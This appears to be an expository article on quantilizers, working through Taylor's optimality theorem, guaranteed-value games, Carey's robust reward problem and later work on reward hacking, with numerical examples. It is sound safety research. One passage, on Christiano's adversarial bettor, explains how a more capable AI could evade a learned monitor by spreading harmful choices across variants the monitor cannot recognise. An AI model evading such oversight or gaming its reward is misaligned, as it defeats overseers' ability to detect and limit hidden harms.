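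Adding randomness doesn't always limit expected cost. An agent that takes its top-ranked action 90% of the time and otherwise imitates a human still makes a rare top-ranked action far more likely than the human does. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher displayed reward. Occasional random actions don't help, because most of them lead to the corrupt state. Boltzmann-style choice fails for the same reason. Their quantilizing agent does better because it chooses between the two states with equal probability, and so reaches the good one half the time.

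The quantilizer succeeds here because it samples from states rather than actions. If it gave every action the same base probability, it would rank all the actions that lead to the corrupt state first and would never take the one good action unless q were close to 1. The bound would still hold, because an agent picking actions uniformly at random would already reach the corrupt state nearly every time.

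## Why no other policy with the same guarantee earns more

An imitator also keeps its expected hidden cost within k/q, since its expected cost is just k. So do many other policies, and the bound alone gives no reason to prefer a quantilizer. Taylor's second result compares what these policies earn. For any q above 0 and up to 1, consider all the policies P that satisfy this condition:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a), for every non-negative cost function c.

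Among these policies, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected estimated utility, Σ P(a) U(a).

Taylor called the condition the conservative cost constraint. Carey restates the result as a theorem titled "Quantilizer optimality" and credits it to Taylor. MIRI describes quantilization as optimal among strategies "that are low-cost in this respect", so a policy that meets some other standard of safety may earn more. "Optimal" also refers only to U, the agent's own estimate, so the theorem holds even when U is badly wrong and the gains it predicts aren't real.

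The proof first shows that a policy has the guarantee only if it satisfies the probability cap, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. It then finds the policy that earns the most under the cap.

### From the guarantee to the cap

The proof of the bound showed that every policy under the cap has the guarantee. Taylor's first step is to show the converse, that every policy with the guarantee is under the cap. In the five-action example with q = 0.1, the cap on E is 0.1, so a policy that takes E 20% of the time exceeds it. If E has a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions have none, the human's expected cost is 1, so the guarantee allows 10, but the policy's expected cost is 20.

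The same construction works against any policy that gives some action a* a probability P(a*) greater than γ(a*)/q. Let the hidden cost be 1/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost under γ is then exactly 1, while the policy's expected cost is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q.

If an action a* has a base probability of zero, 1/γ(a*) is undefined, so this case needs its own argument. Suppose a* costs 1 and every other action costs 0. The base distribution then has an expected cost of zero, so the guarantee requires a policy's expected cost to be zero as well. Any policy that takes a* with positive probability violates it. Carey proves this case as a separate part of the theorem, showing that a policy that takes an action outside the demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly.

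When the actions form a continuum, the argument puts the cost on a small set of actions instead of a single one. The cap then means that no set is more than 1/q times as likely under the policy as it is under γ.

The guarantee and the cap are therefore the same condition. The guarantee covers infinitely many cost functions, but a designer can check it with one comparison per action, without considering harm. If M is the largest value of P(a)/γ(a), the policy's expected hidden cost is at most M times the base cost, and no smaller multiple would be correct for every cost function.

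### Filling the best actions first

The second step is to divide a total probability of 1 among the actions, with each action a getting at most γ(a)/q. At q = 0.1, the limits are 0.1 for E, 0.9 for D, 2 for C, 3 for B and 4 for A. The 0.1-quantilizer earns as much as possible within these limits because it gives E its full 0.1 and then D its full 0.9, which uses up all the probability.

An exchange argument shows that this is the best division. If a policy under the cap gives some probability to a lower-ranked action b while a higher-ranked action a is still below its limit, we can move probability from b to a until b has none left or a reaches its limit. Moving probability δ changes expected utility by δ × (U(a) − U(b)), which is never negative, and the policy still obeys the cap. With finitely many actions, repeating this eventually leaves no such pair, and the policy is then a quantilizer.

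A natural rival is a mixture that takes the top-ranked action with probability w and imitates the human the rest of the time. Its probability of taking E is w + 0.01(1 − w), because imitation sometimes produces E as well. At q = 0.1 this can be at most 0.1, so w can be at most 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. At that limit, the mixture earns

(1/11) × 100 + (10/11) × 3.34 ≈ 12.1,

compared with 15.4 for the quantilizer. Both take E a tenth of the time. The difference lies in the other nine tenths, which the quantilizer spends entirely on D and the mixture spreads over A, B, C and D in the human's proportions.

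| Action | Mixture | 0.1-quantilizer | Probability moved to D | Gain in expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.364 | 0 | 0.364 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.273 | 0 | 0.273 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.182 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.082 | 0.9 | – | – |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – |

The three moves add 3.27, which is the whole gap between 12.1 and 15.4.

The gap is much wider when there are many actions. If the 10,000 equally likely trading plans have expected profits of $1, $2, up to $10,000, the human averages about $5,000. At q = 0.01, a mixture with the same guarantee can maximize only once in 101 draws, and it earns about $5,050. A 0.01-quantilizer always draws from the best 100 plans and earns about $9,950.

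The mixture has one advantage that the theorem leaves out, which is that its expected cost stays far below the limit in most cases. If the hidden cost falls on D, at 11.1 per use, the mixture's expected cost is about 0.9 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is 10. The mixture reaches its limit only when the harm is on E, whereas the quantilizer reaches it when the harm is on D, E or both.

The same comparison applies to any policy that never takes an action with zero base probability. Carey's version of the theorem starts from an arbitrary policy and sets q to the smallest value of γ(a)/P(a), which is 1/M. The quantilizer with that q has the same guarantee as the original policy and earns at least as much.

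| Policy | M | Expected U | Expected U of the matching quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 2.5 | 1 | 6.35 |
| Always take C | 5 | 4 | 9.7 |
| Skip the top 1% of γ, draw from the next 10% | 10 | 5.8 | 15.4 |
| Mix imitating and maximizing, with w = 1/11 | 10 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Make P(a) proportional to γ(a) × U(a) | 29.9 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Always take E | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fifth policy comes close because it moves most of its extra probability to E. The last policy is itself a quantilizer, with q = 0.01.

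### When the best policy is unique

An exchange raises expected utility whenever the two actions have different utilities. A policy can therefore match the quantilizer's expected utility only if it gives every action above or below the threshold the same probability as the quantilizer does. It can differ only in how it divides probability among actions tied at the threshold. The best policy is unique if only one action with positive base probability is at the threshold, or if all the tied actions fit entirely within the top q of base probability.

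Otherwise there are many best policies. When D had the same utility as C and q was 0.2, three ways of handling the tie all earned 8.8, so all three are equally good under the theorem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares probability among tied actions in proportion to γ. This has a small safety advantage because it multiplies the probability of each tied action by the same factor, which keeps the largest increase among them as low as possible.

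### The same calculation in finance

The 15.4 that a 0.1-quantilizer earns is the average estimated utility of the best tenth of what the human does. Finance uses the same kind of average for losses in conditional value at risk, which at the 90% level is roughly the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, also calls it the superquantile, a name meant for uses outside finance.

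If the utilities in the five-action example are a bank's losses in five scenarios, in millions of dollars, and the base probabilities are the chances of those scenarios, the bank's conditional value at risk at the 90% level is $15.4 million. The arithmetic is the same as for the quantilizer, but the bank wants the number to be low and the quantilizer's designers want it to be high.

Rockafellar also describes the superquantile in a dual form, as the highest expected loss that can result from changing the nominal probabilities of the scenarios. No change may make a scenario more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely, where α is the level, here 0.9. Replacing 1 − α with q turns this limit into the probability cap, and replacing losses with utilities turns the maximization into the second step of Taylor's proof. That step is therefore a standard result in the theory of risk. Taylor's first step adds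 a reason to impose the cap on an agent, which is that a guarantee against unknown harms requires it.

The bank's nominal probabilities may come from limited data or guesswork, so it asks how large its expected loss could be if they were wrong by a factor of up to ten. A quantilizer, by contrast, actually makes D and E ten times as likely as they are under γ, because it controls which action happens. Its factor of ten doesn't represent doubt about γ.

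A third formula from Rockafellar gives a quick check that no better policy exists. Pick any number t. No policy under the cap can earn more than

t + (1/q) Σ γ(a) max(0, U(a) − t).

This holds because an action's utility is at most t plus any excess over t, and under the cap a policy can multiply the average excess by at most 1/q. In the example with q = 0.1, t = 10 gives a ceiling of 10 + 10 × 0.01 × 90 = 19. Lowering t to 6 gives 6 + 10 × 0.01 × 94 = 15.4. The quantilizer earns exactly 15.4, so no policy under the cap can earn more. The lowest ceiling always equals the quantilizer's earnings, and setting t to the threshold utility always gives that ceiling.

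The same average appears in an economic model of wishful thinking. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) connects the behaviour of people who distort their beliefs in a hopeful direction with the average of the top 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0 the model is ordinary expected utility, which corresponds to an imitator (q = 1). At α = 1 it is extreme optimism, which corresponds to the limit as q approaches 0. Unlike a wishful thinker, who only believes the odds are better, a quantilizer gets better odds to the extent that U is accurate.

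### What "for every cost function" buys, and its price

Because the guarantee covers every non-negative cost function, nobody has to know which actions are harmful, how harmful they are, or what kind of harm they do. But people often know something about harm, and the theorem doesn't use that knowledge. Suppose that in the five-action example they know that k is 1 and that no action can do more than 20 units of harm. An agent could then maximize 46% of the time and imitate the human otherwise. It would take E about 46.5% of the time, so E would add at most about 9.3 to its expected cost. Every other action would be 0.54 times as likely as it is for the human, so together they would add at most 0.54. The total is below 10, the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer, and the agent earns 47.8, compared with the quantilizer's 15.4.

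This does not contradict the theorem. The mixture exceeds the cap on E, and it is acceptable only because the ceiling of 20 rules out the cost functions that would make its expected cost too high. If the ceiling is wrong and E costs 100, the mixture's expected cost is 46.5, while the quantilizer's is still 10.

The guarantee also covers implausible cost functions, such as one that assigns damage only to 37 unrelated trading plans out of the 10,000. Real harms usually have causes, and plans that share those causes tend to do similar damage. Suppose the damage from a plan depends only on the size of its orders, and the plans fall into ten size classes that the human uses equally often. The agent then only needs to limit how much more likely it makes each class than the human does, instead of each plan. At q = 0.1 the limit is a factor of ten, so the agent can choose the most profitable plan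 every time, which makes that plan's class exactly ten times as likely. The expected damage is at most 10k, and the agent earns $10,000, while a 0.1-quantilizer earns about $9,500.

That is a poor trade unless people are very sure about order size. If the plan does harm for an unrelated reason, the expected damage can be 10,000k.

### Guarding only against learnable costs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a compromise in a comment on Taylor's 2015 post. He saw two practical obstacles to quantilizing. First, there seemed to be no efficient way, in general, to draw actions from the required distribution. Second, it was unclear how to train a quantilizer, even with a type of model that could represent a good one, because the developers cannot score a model on the objective, which is its performance under every possible cost function.

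Christiano suggested guarding only against cost functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently and learn. Developers could then train two models together. One would search for a cost function that makes the agent look much worse than the base distribution, and the other would adjust the agent to earn utility while preventing the first from finding such a function. Christiano thought this resembled what people already did, and called it a sensible-looking adjustment to apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's behaviour.

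Taylor replied that sampling would be enough if q is not too low, and that an adversarial game could also work, apparently without learning a cost function. In the game, one system chooses an action and another bets, at fixed odds, that the action came from the AI rather than the base distribution.

Betting odds can enforce the cap. For q = 0.1, suppose the bettor sees an action that is equally likely to have come from the AI or from a human. It can decline to bet, or it can bet and win $1 if the action came from the AI but lose $10 if it came from the human. If the human takes E 1% of the time and the AI takes it 20% of the time, always betting on E earns the bettor an average of 0.5 × 0.20 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $10 = $0.05 per round. If the AI takes E 10% of the time, the bettor breaks even. The bettor can expect to profit only from actions that the AI takes more often than the cap allows,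 so an AI trained to gain utility while leaving the bettor no profit would move toward quantilizing.

Christiano answered that the original comment was describing this game, and that it still covers only learnable cost functions. This is because a betting strategy is equivalent to a cost function. If c(a) is the amount the bettor stakes on action a, its expected winnings are half of (Σ P(a) c(a) − (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)), which is positive exactly when the agent violates the guarantee for c. A perfect bettor would enforce the cap on every action, but a trained one can enforce it only for patterns it has learned to recognize.

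How much protection this loses depends on how capable the bettor is relative to the AI. If the AI overuses one trading plan, a bettor with enough examples will notice. But if the AI spreads its choices over a million variants of a harmful plan, the bettor may never see the same one twice and has to work out what they have in common. A more capable AI could find a profitable family of plans whose common feature the bettor cannot detect. The AI would then exceed the cap on that family without losing any bets, and the 1/q limit would no longer apply to the harm those plans do.

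## The best guaranteed value when the utility estimate may be wrong

In the five-action example, a 0.1-quantilizer earns 15.4 by its own estimate, compared with 3.34 for the human, but it may do up to ten times the human's hidden harm. Nothing in the cost constraint settles whether that trade is worth making, because the constraint never weighs utility against harm. Taylor's second post on quantilizers, from January 2016, puts both on one scale by measuring hidden cost in the same units as utility. The true value of an action is then

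V(a) = U(a) − c(a).

The agent knows U and γ, and it knows that the human's average hidden cost is at most k. A policy's guaranteed value is its lowest expected true value across all hidden costs that fit these facts. Taylor looked for the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

### A game against the worst hidden cost

The problem can be written as a game with two moves. First the agent picks a policy P. Then an adversary, who knows P but not which action the agent will draw, picks any non-negative hidden cost with an average of at most k under γ. The adversary represents ignorance of the true hidden cost. A policy that guarantees some value against the adversary achieves at least that value whatever the true hidden cost is.

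The adversary has a budget of k to spend. A cost of c(a) on action a uses up γ(a) c(a) of the budget and lowers the agent's expected value by P(a) c(a), so each unit spent on a hurts the agent by P(a)/γ(a). The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the action with the largest ratio. If M is that ratio, the expected hidden cost is kM, and the policy's guaranteed value is

Σ P(a) U(a) − kM.

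A policy that takes an action with a base probability of zero has no guaranteed value, because that action could do any amount of harm without adding to the expected cost under the base distribution, which is what the budget limits.

Some quantilizer always does best in this game. For any policy whose largest ratio M is finite, the optimality theorem guarantees that the quantilizer with q = 1/M earns at least as much estimated utility and has a largest ratio of at most M. Its guaranteed value is therefore at least as high as the original policy's, so the agent only has to choose q. With k = 1, the quantilizers in the example compare as follows.

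| q | Expected U | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.34 | 1 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 2 | 3.48 |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 24.8 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The best value of q is 0.1, which guarantees 5.4, and no policy of any kind can guarantee more. To see why, suppose the hidden cost is 94.6 for E, 0.6 for D and zero for every other action. The human's average cost is then 0.01 × 94.6 + 0.09 × 0.6 = 1, as the rules require. D and E both have a true value of 5.4, and every other action is worth 4 or less, so even an agent that knew these costs in advance could not get more than 5.4.

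The guarantee depends on the adversary not seeing which action the agent draws. An adversary who saw the action first would put the whole budget on it, making the cost 11.1 when the agent takes D and 100 when it takes E. The 0.1-quantilizer would then lose 20 on average instead of 10, and its value would fall to −4.6. Most hidden harms don't depend on anyone seeing the agent's choice. A plan that crashes the market, for example, does so whether or not anyone sees the agent choose it. But a rival trader who sees each order and reacts to it could act much like this adversary.

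### Errors in both directions

Taylor's post starts from a slightly weaker assumption than the one above. It lets the estimate be wrong in either direction and limits only the average size of the error:

Σ γ(a) |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

Some actions may then be better than they look. This doesn't change the worst case, because the adversary gains nothing by making an action's true value V higher than U. If V meets the condition, lowering it to U wherever it is higher cannot increase the average error, so the condition still holds, and no policy earns more than it did before. In the worst case, then, U is never too low, and U − V is the same non-negative hidden cost as in the original game.

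This argument works only if people count the size of every error, whether it is an underestimate or an overestimate. If they know only the net error, a large hidden benefit in one action can mask a disastrous hidden cost in another. In the earlier example, where A had a hidden benefit of 250 and E a hidden cost of 10,100, the net average cost was 1, but the average size of the error was 0.40 × 250 + 0.01 × 10,100 = 201. People who compared a trader's results for a year with the sum of the estimates would see only the net figure. To find the average size of the error, they would have to check the estimates one action at a time.

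### When the best guarantee is negative

The 2016 post also lets the agent do nothing, which has a value of zero. If the agent acts only with some probability, its guaranteed value is that probability times the guaranteed value of the policy it follows when it acts. For example, acting half the time halves the guaranteed gain or loss. The agent should therefore use the best quantilizer every time if that quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value, and otherwise do nothing.

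In the example, the agent stops acting once the error limit k reaches 3.34, the human's average estimated utility. At that limit, the hidden cost of every action could equal its estimated utility, which would make all five actions worthless. At k = 4, the best quantilizer is the imitator, with a guaranteed value of −0.66. The human's work may still be very valuable, but an error limit of 4 doesn't rule out that it does more harm than good.

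This rule makes sense only if zero on the utility scale is the value of doing nothing. Adding 10 to every estimate would leave the ranking and the best q unchanged, but it could turn a decision to do nothing into a decision to act. Inaction must also have no hidden costs, which is plausible for a trading agent that can leave its money in cash but much less so for an autopilot in the middle of a landing.

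### When the missing part may be good

So far everything missing from U has been assumed harmful, at least in the worst case. Carey relaxes this assumption with a more general set-up, the robust reward problem. It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a distribution of human demonstrations (the base distribution γ), and a set of possible implicit rewards. An action's performance is its explicit reward plus its implicit reward, which is the hidden cost with the sign reversed.

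The agent's only information about the implicit reward is that it averages at least −k over the demonstrations, a condition Carey calls k-adequate demonstration. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions still has to get it roughly right when showing the task. The condition limits only the net error, so hidden bonuses can offset hidden harms in the human's average. The best policy depends on how large the bonuses and harms can be.

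Suppose first that no action has a hidden bonus larger than b. Ordinary trades, for instance, may help to keep a market liquid, a benefit that an objective based on profit leaves out. With the weaker cost bound that applies in this case, a q-quantilizer has a guaranteed value of

Σ P(a) U(a) − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The last term comes from the bonuses the agent stops collecting. Let k and b both be 1. In the worst case for the 0.1-quantilizer, A, B, C and D each carry a bonus of 1, and E has a cost of 199. The human's net cost is 0.01 × 199 − 0.99 × 1 = 1, which is within the limit k. The quantilizer's net cost is 0.1 × 199 − 0.9 × 1 = 19, and subtracting this from its estimated 15.4 leaves −3.6.

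Quantilizing is still the best kind of policy here, but with a larger q. The weaker bound comes from adding b to every hidden cost. This lowers the value of every policy equally and leaves the original game with a base cost of k + b. The agent should therefore choose q as if the human did k + b units of harm on average.

In the example, this raises the best q from 0.1 to 0.6. The 0.6-quantilizer drops only A and makes each of the other actions about 1.67 times as likely. It earns 4.9 by its own estimate and guarantees about 2.57, while the imitator guarantees 2.34. Allowing bonuses of up to 1 shrinks the best quantilizer's advantage over the imitator from about 3.1 to about 0.2.

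### A ceiling on losses instead

Carey's second case reverses the limits, so hidden bonuses can be any size but no action can do more than L units of hidden harm. With L = 20 and k = 1, the maximizer's guaranteed value is 100 − 20 = 80 and the imitator's is 3.34 − 1 = 2.34. The 0.1-quantilizer's is 15.4 − 20 = −4.6, which is worse than doing nothing.

The quantilizer does badly because it never takes A, B or C, and a large bonus on any one of these can keep the human's average cost low even when every other action is harmful. Suppose A has a bonus of 27.5 and each of the other actions has a cost of 20. The human's average cost is 0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 27.5 = 1, which is within the limit. The quantilizer never takes A, so its cost is always 20. The maximizer's cost is also 20, but its utility before subtracting that cost is 100, which leaves 80.

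The same reasoning covers every other policy. Let m be the smallest value of P(a)/γ(a). The policy is then equivalent to imitating the human with probability m and otherwise following some second policy, one that never takes the action with the smallest ratio. The adversary puts a huge bonus on that action and a cost of L on all the others. The result is

m × (the imitator's guaranteed value) + (1 − m) × (the second policy's expected U − L).

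The second policy can't have a higher expected U than the maximizer. So the whole expression is at most a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and the maximizer's, and a weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. The agent should maximize or imitate, whichever has the better guarantee, and gains nothing from a compromise. (Carey's theorem has the stronger statement that no policy can exceed either number. That can't be right as written, since the maximizer's own 80 exceeds the imitator's 2.34, but the conclusion needs only the weaker version.)

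Maximizing gives the best guaranteed value in the example as long as L is below 97.66. It does not use the demonstrations, so a maximizer would also take an action that no human has ever tried, provided the ceiling applies to that action too. The guarantee then depends on the ceiling being correct. If people believe that no action can cost more than 20 and E actually costs 1,000, the maximizer ends up with −900. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of such a ceiling for an agent that acts in the open world. A ceiling is easier to believe when the agent can only lose the money in one account or move pieces on a board.

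### No limit in either direction

If bonuses and losses can both be any size, only a policy that imitates the human exactly has a guaranteed value. Any other policy takes at least one action more often than the human does and another less often. The adversary can put a loss on the first action and a bonus on the second, sized to cancel in the human's average but not in the agent's.

Even a tiny departure from the human's behaviour can make the average hidden cost arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent takes E 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, takes A 39.9% of the time instead of 40%, and otherwise matches the human. This raises its expected estimated utility by about 0.1. If E has a hidden cost of 1,000,000 and A has a hidden bonus of 25,000, the human's average hidden cost is zero, since 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 0.40 × 25,000. The agent's is 11,000 − 9,975 = 1,025. Multiplying both the cost and the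 bonus by a thousand also multiplies the agent's average by a thousand, while the human's stays at zero.

A machine that learns to imitate people from a finite number of examples will differ from them by at least this much somewhere. So, taken literally, the result means that no imitator developers could train has a guarantee.

The table collects the guaranteed values in the example, with k = 1.

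| Policy | Only hidden harms | Bonuses up to 1 | Any bonus, losses up to 20 | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 0.6-quantilizer | 3.23 | 2.57 | −15.1 | None |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 5.4 | −3.6 | −4.6 | None |
| Maximizer | 0 | −99 | 80 | None |

The imitator's row never changes because its expected hidden cost is, by definition, the human's average. Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilizing gives a useful guarantee only when hidden bonuses have a limit.

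That is less discouraging than it looks from the last column, because the task moves back into the first column if we count only harms. But this makes k larger. In the example just given, the human's net cost of zero becomes a gross cost of 10,000, and at that level the agent should do nothing.

### Why not cut off the top as well?

In Taylor's game, skipping the highest-ranked actions loses utility without reducing the worst expected cost, because the adversary puts the cost on D when the agent leaves out E. The agent that skips the top 1% of γ and draws from the next 10% has a guaranteed value of 5.8 − 10 = −4.2, compared with 5.4 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

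A limit of k on the average error allows a hidden cost of up to k/γ(a) on any action a, whatever its estimate. E can be very harmful because people rarely take it, and its score of 100 doesn't raise the maximum hidden cost. Someone who regards a very high score as a bad sign has a further belief about where the errors are that the game doesn't include.

Knowing that some estimates are more reliable than others can change which policy is best. Suppose people have checked the estimates for A, B, C and D, and know that hidden costs on these four contribute at most 1 to the human's average. Nobody has checked E, whose true value could be anywhere from −100 to 100. The best policy then never takes E. It draws from B, C and D in the human's proportions, which makes each about 1.7 times as likely as it is for the human, and it guarantees a value of about 1.6. Every ordinary quantilizer takes E at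 least as often as the human does, and the best of them, the imitator, guarantees 0.34.

The winning policy is still a kind of quantilizer. It ranks E by the worst value E might have, which moves E from the top of the list to the bottom, and then samples from the top 59% of γ in the new order.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) develops a version in which the agent has this sort of information about every option. The agent has a probability distribution over each option's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of a single estimate. The distribution is narrow where the agent has good evidence and wide where it is guessing. The reliability limit requires the average surprise under γ to be at most B, where surprise is −log of the probability density that the agent gave to the true value.

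Surprise can then replace hidden cost in the 1/q bound. Gillen adds a constant C to keep surprise from being negative, then shows that its average under the policy is at most (B + C)/q, where 1/q is again the largest factor by which the policy raises any probability. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across all utility functions that satisfy this limit.

Under this rule, the adversary uses up a lot of its allowance to assign a low true value where the distribution is narrow, and very little where it is wide. An option with a high but uncertain estimate is therefore a poor choice. Gillen solved some small artificial cases by numerical optimization. The best policy was sometimes exactly a quantilizer, and in other cases it cut off the upper end, where the estimates were too noisy. Gillen notes that with Taylor's limit on the average distance between U and V, the best policy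 is always a quantilizer.

Both versions have the practical advantage that developers can estimate the reliability limit from data. They could hold back some examples of human behaviour, test the utility estimate on them, and derive q from the result without deciding how much harm is tolerable. Limits from theory alone tend to be loose. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16% on the error of a program for reading handwritten digits, when its actual error is around 1.8%. A limit this loose is still valid, but it would make the agent far more cautious than necessary.

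### Measuring the error in other ways

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of game for language models, with a different measure of error. The system must choose a response to a prompt. The base distribution is a pre-trained language model, and the estimate of utility comes from a reward model, a second model that scores responses. The paper assumes that the average *squared* error of these scores under the base distribution is at most ε².

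Squaring counts one large error more heavily than many small ones. A hidden cost of 100 on E amounts to an average error of 1, but an average squared error of 100. If nothing else limits the true values, the worst expected overestimate for a policy P is

ε × √(Σ P(a)²/γ(a)).

The sum under the root is the policy's average value of P(a)/γ(a). It replaces M, the largest value of that ratio, which was used in the original game. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm must have some shortfall of this form, and that an algorithm with a chi-squared penalty does as well as this limit allows.

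The best policy in this game is no longer a quantilizer. It still has a threshold t and never takes an action whose estimated utility is below t, but above the threshold it makes P(a) proportional to γ(a) × (U(a) − t). The probability of an action therefore depends on how far its estimate exceeds t, whereas a quantilizer ignores the size of the differences between estimates. For the five actions with ε = 10, the best policy takes E about 49% of the time, C 24%, D 20% and B 7%. It guarantees a value of about 1.5, compared with about 1.1 for the best quantilizer.

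Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation instead. The true reward can be any function that has a correlation of r with the estimate under a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. They work out the adversary's best reply exactly. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, a policy's guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

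r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²),

where u is the policy's improvement in estimated reward, in standard deviations of the estimate, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. As in Taylor's game, the guarantee disappears if the policy does things that the reference policy never does. In five simulated environments, agents trained with this objective had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that maximizes the estimate minus a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy.

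For the five actions with r = 0.5, the formula strongly favours the maximizer. Always taking E guarantees an improvement of about 3.5 standard deviations over the human, while the 0.1-quantilizer could do about 1.8 standard deviations worse than the human. This is because E accounts for about 96% of the variance in the estimate, even though the human takes it only 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore hardly possible unless E really is good, so assuming the correlation means assuming most of what the adversary was meant to call into question. The correlation would also be hard to measure from the human's record, because there is a better than one in three chance that the human never takes E in 100 tries.

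## What q trades, and how to choose it

Lowering q raises both the quantilizer's expected estimated utility and k/q, the limit on its expected hidden cost. The guaranteed value in Taylor's game is the first minus the second. In the five-action example with k = 1, it peaks at q = 0.1:

| q | Expected U | Cost limit k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.34 | 1 | 2.34 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.67 | 3.23 |
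| 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.33 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 5.7 to expected utility and 5 to the cost limit, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds 84.6 to expected utility but 90 to the cost limit, and no guarantee remains.

Halving q doubles the bound on expected cost in every problem. The resulting gain in utility depends on how much better the best actions are than the rest, so no single q suits every task.

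### The best q for a given k

To choose the best q, the agent should go down the ranking, adding actions until the next one's estimated utility is no higher than the value already guaranteed. To see why, let S be the sum of γ(a) U(a) over the top q share. Expected utility is S/q, and the guaranteed value is (S − k)/q. This is a running average whose total starts at −k instead of zero, so adding the next action raises it only if that action's estimated utility is higher than the current value.

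In the example, the debt is 1. E contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, which cancels the debt and leaves an average of 0. D contributes 0.09 × 6 = 0.54, which raises the average to 0.54/0.1 = 5.4. C has an estimated utility of only 4, so including it would lower the average, and the agent stops at q = 0.1.

The same rule can be written as a condition on a utility threshold t:

Σ γ(a) max(0, U(a) − t) = k.

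The left side is the base distribution's average excess above t. It is zero when t is above every estimate and grows as t decreases. When it reaches k, the best q is the total base probability of the actions whose estimates are above t, and the guaranteed value is t. For k = 1 this happens at t = 5.4, since 0.01 × 94.6 + 0.09 × 0.6 = 1.

These excesses, 94.6 for E and 0.6 for D, are the hidden costs used earlier to show why no policy can guarantee more than 5.4. In general, hidden costs that average k are just enough to lower every action above t to t.

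The table gives the best q in the example for each range of k.

| Base cost k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.94 | 0.01 | 100 − 100k |
| 0.94 to 1.14 | 0.1 | 15.4 − 10k |
| 1.14 to 1.74 | 0.3 | 7.8 − 3.33k |
| 1.74 to 2.34 | 0.6 | 4.9 − 1.67k |
| 2.34 to 3.34 | 1 | 3.34 − k |

A small change in k can greatly change the best q, which is 0.01 at k = 0.9 and 0.3 at k = 1.2. Underestimating k also lowers the guarantee more than overestimating it does. If people believe k is 0.9 when it is 1.2, they choose q = 0.01 and get a guarantee of −20 instead of 3.8. If they believe k is 1.2 when it is 0.9, they choose q = 0.3 and get 4.8 instead of 10. For a fixed q, the guarantee falls by 1/q for each unit by which people underestimate k.

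### When to imitate and when to maximize

Imitation is best once k reaches the base distribution's mean utility minus its minimum, which is 3.34 − 1 = 2.34 in the example. At that level, hidden costs could make every action worth no more than A, the worst one, so the ranking might be useless. Below that level, dropping at least the worst action is always better than imitation. If a human occasionally does something with a very low estimated utility, leaving out the bottom 1% raises the cost limit by only about 1%.

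At the other end, taking only the top-ranked action is best if k is at most that action's base probability times its lead over the runner-up. For E, which leads by 94, this holds for k up to 0.01 × 94 = 0.94. Most rankings have a much smaller lead at the top. Among the 10,000 trading plans with evenly spaced profits up to $10,000, the best leads by only $1, so k would have to be at most a hundredth of a cent.

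If k is $100, as in the earlier trading example, the best policy draws from the top 1,414 plans (a q of about 0.14) and guarantees about $8,590. The imitator guarantees about $4,900. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees about −$50, because its cost limit of $10,000 is slightly more than its expected earnings of $9,950.

When estimates are spread evenly over a range R, as they are here, the best q is approximately √(2k/R). A tenfold cut in q is therefore justified only if k is a hundred times smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues derive a similar rule for their quantilizing agent's reward threshold. If a fraction x of the states are corrupt, they recommend a threshold of 1 − √x. They assume high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction √x of the states then pass. Their rule lacks the factor of 2 because their proof counts only the threshold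 reward for each uncorrupted state that passes, not the higher average.

Their experiment is a poor test of this rule. For a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, the rule recommends a threshold of 0.8. With only one good tile, the average true rewards for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05, so the recommended threshold did worst. With four good tiles, the averages were 0.74, 0.67 and 0.77. But all three thresholds accept the good and corrupt tiles and reject the empty ones, which display 0.1, so they should do equally well. The gap with one good tile is too large to be chance over 100 runs, and presumably comes from the implementation. The proof also requires at least five tiles to pass the threshold, and only the grid with four good tiles has that many.

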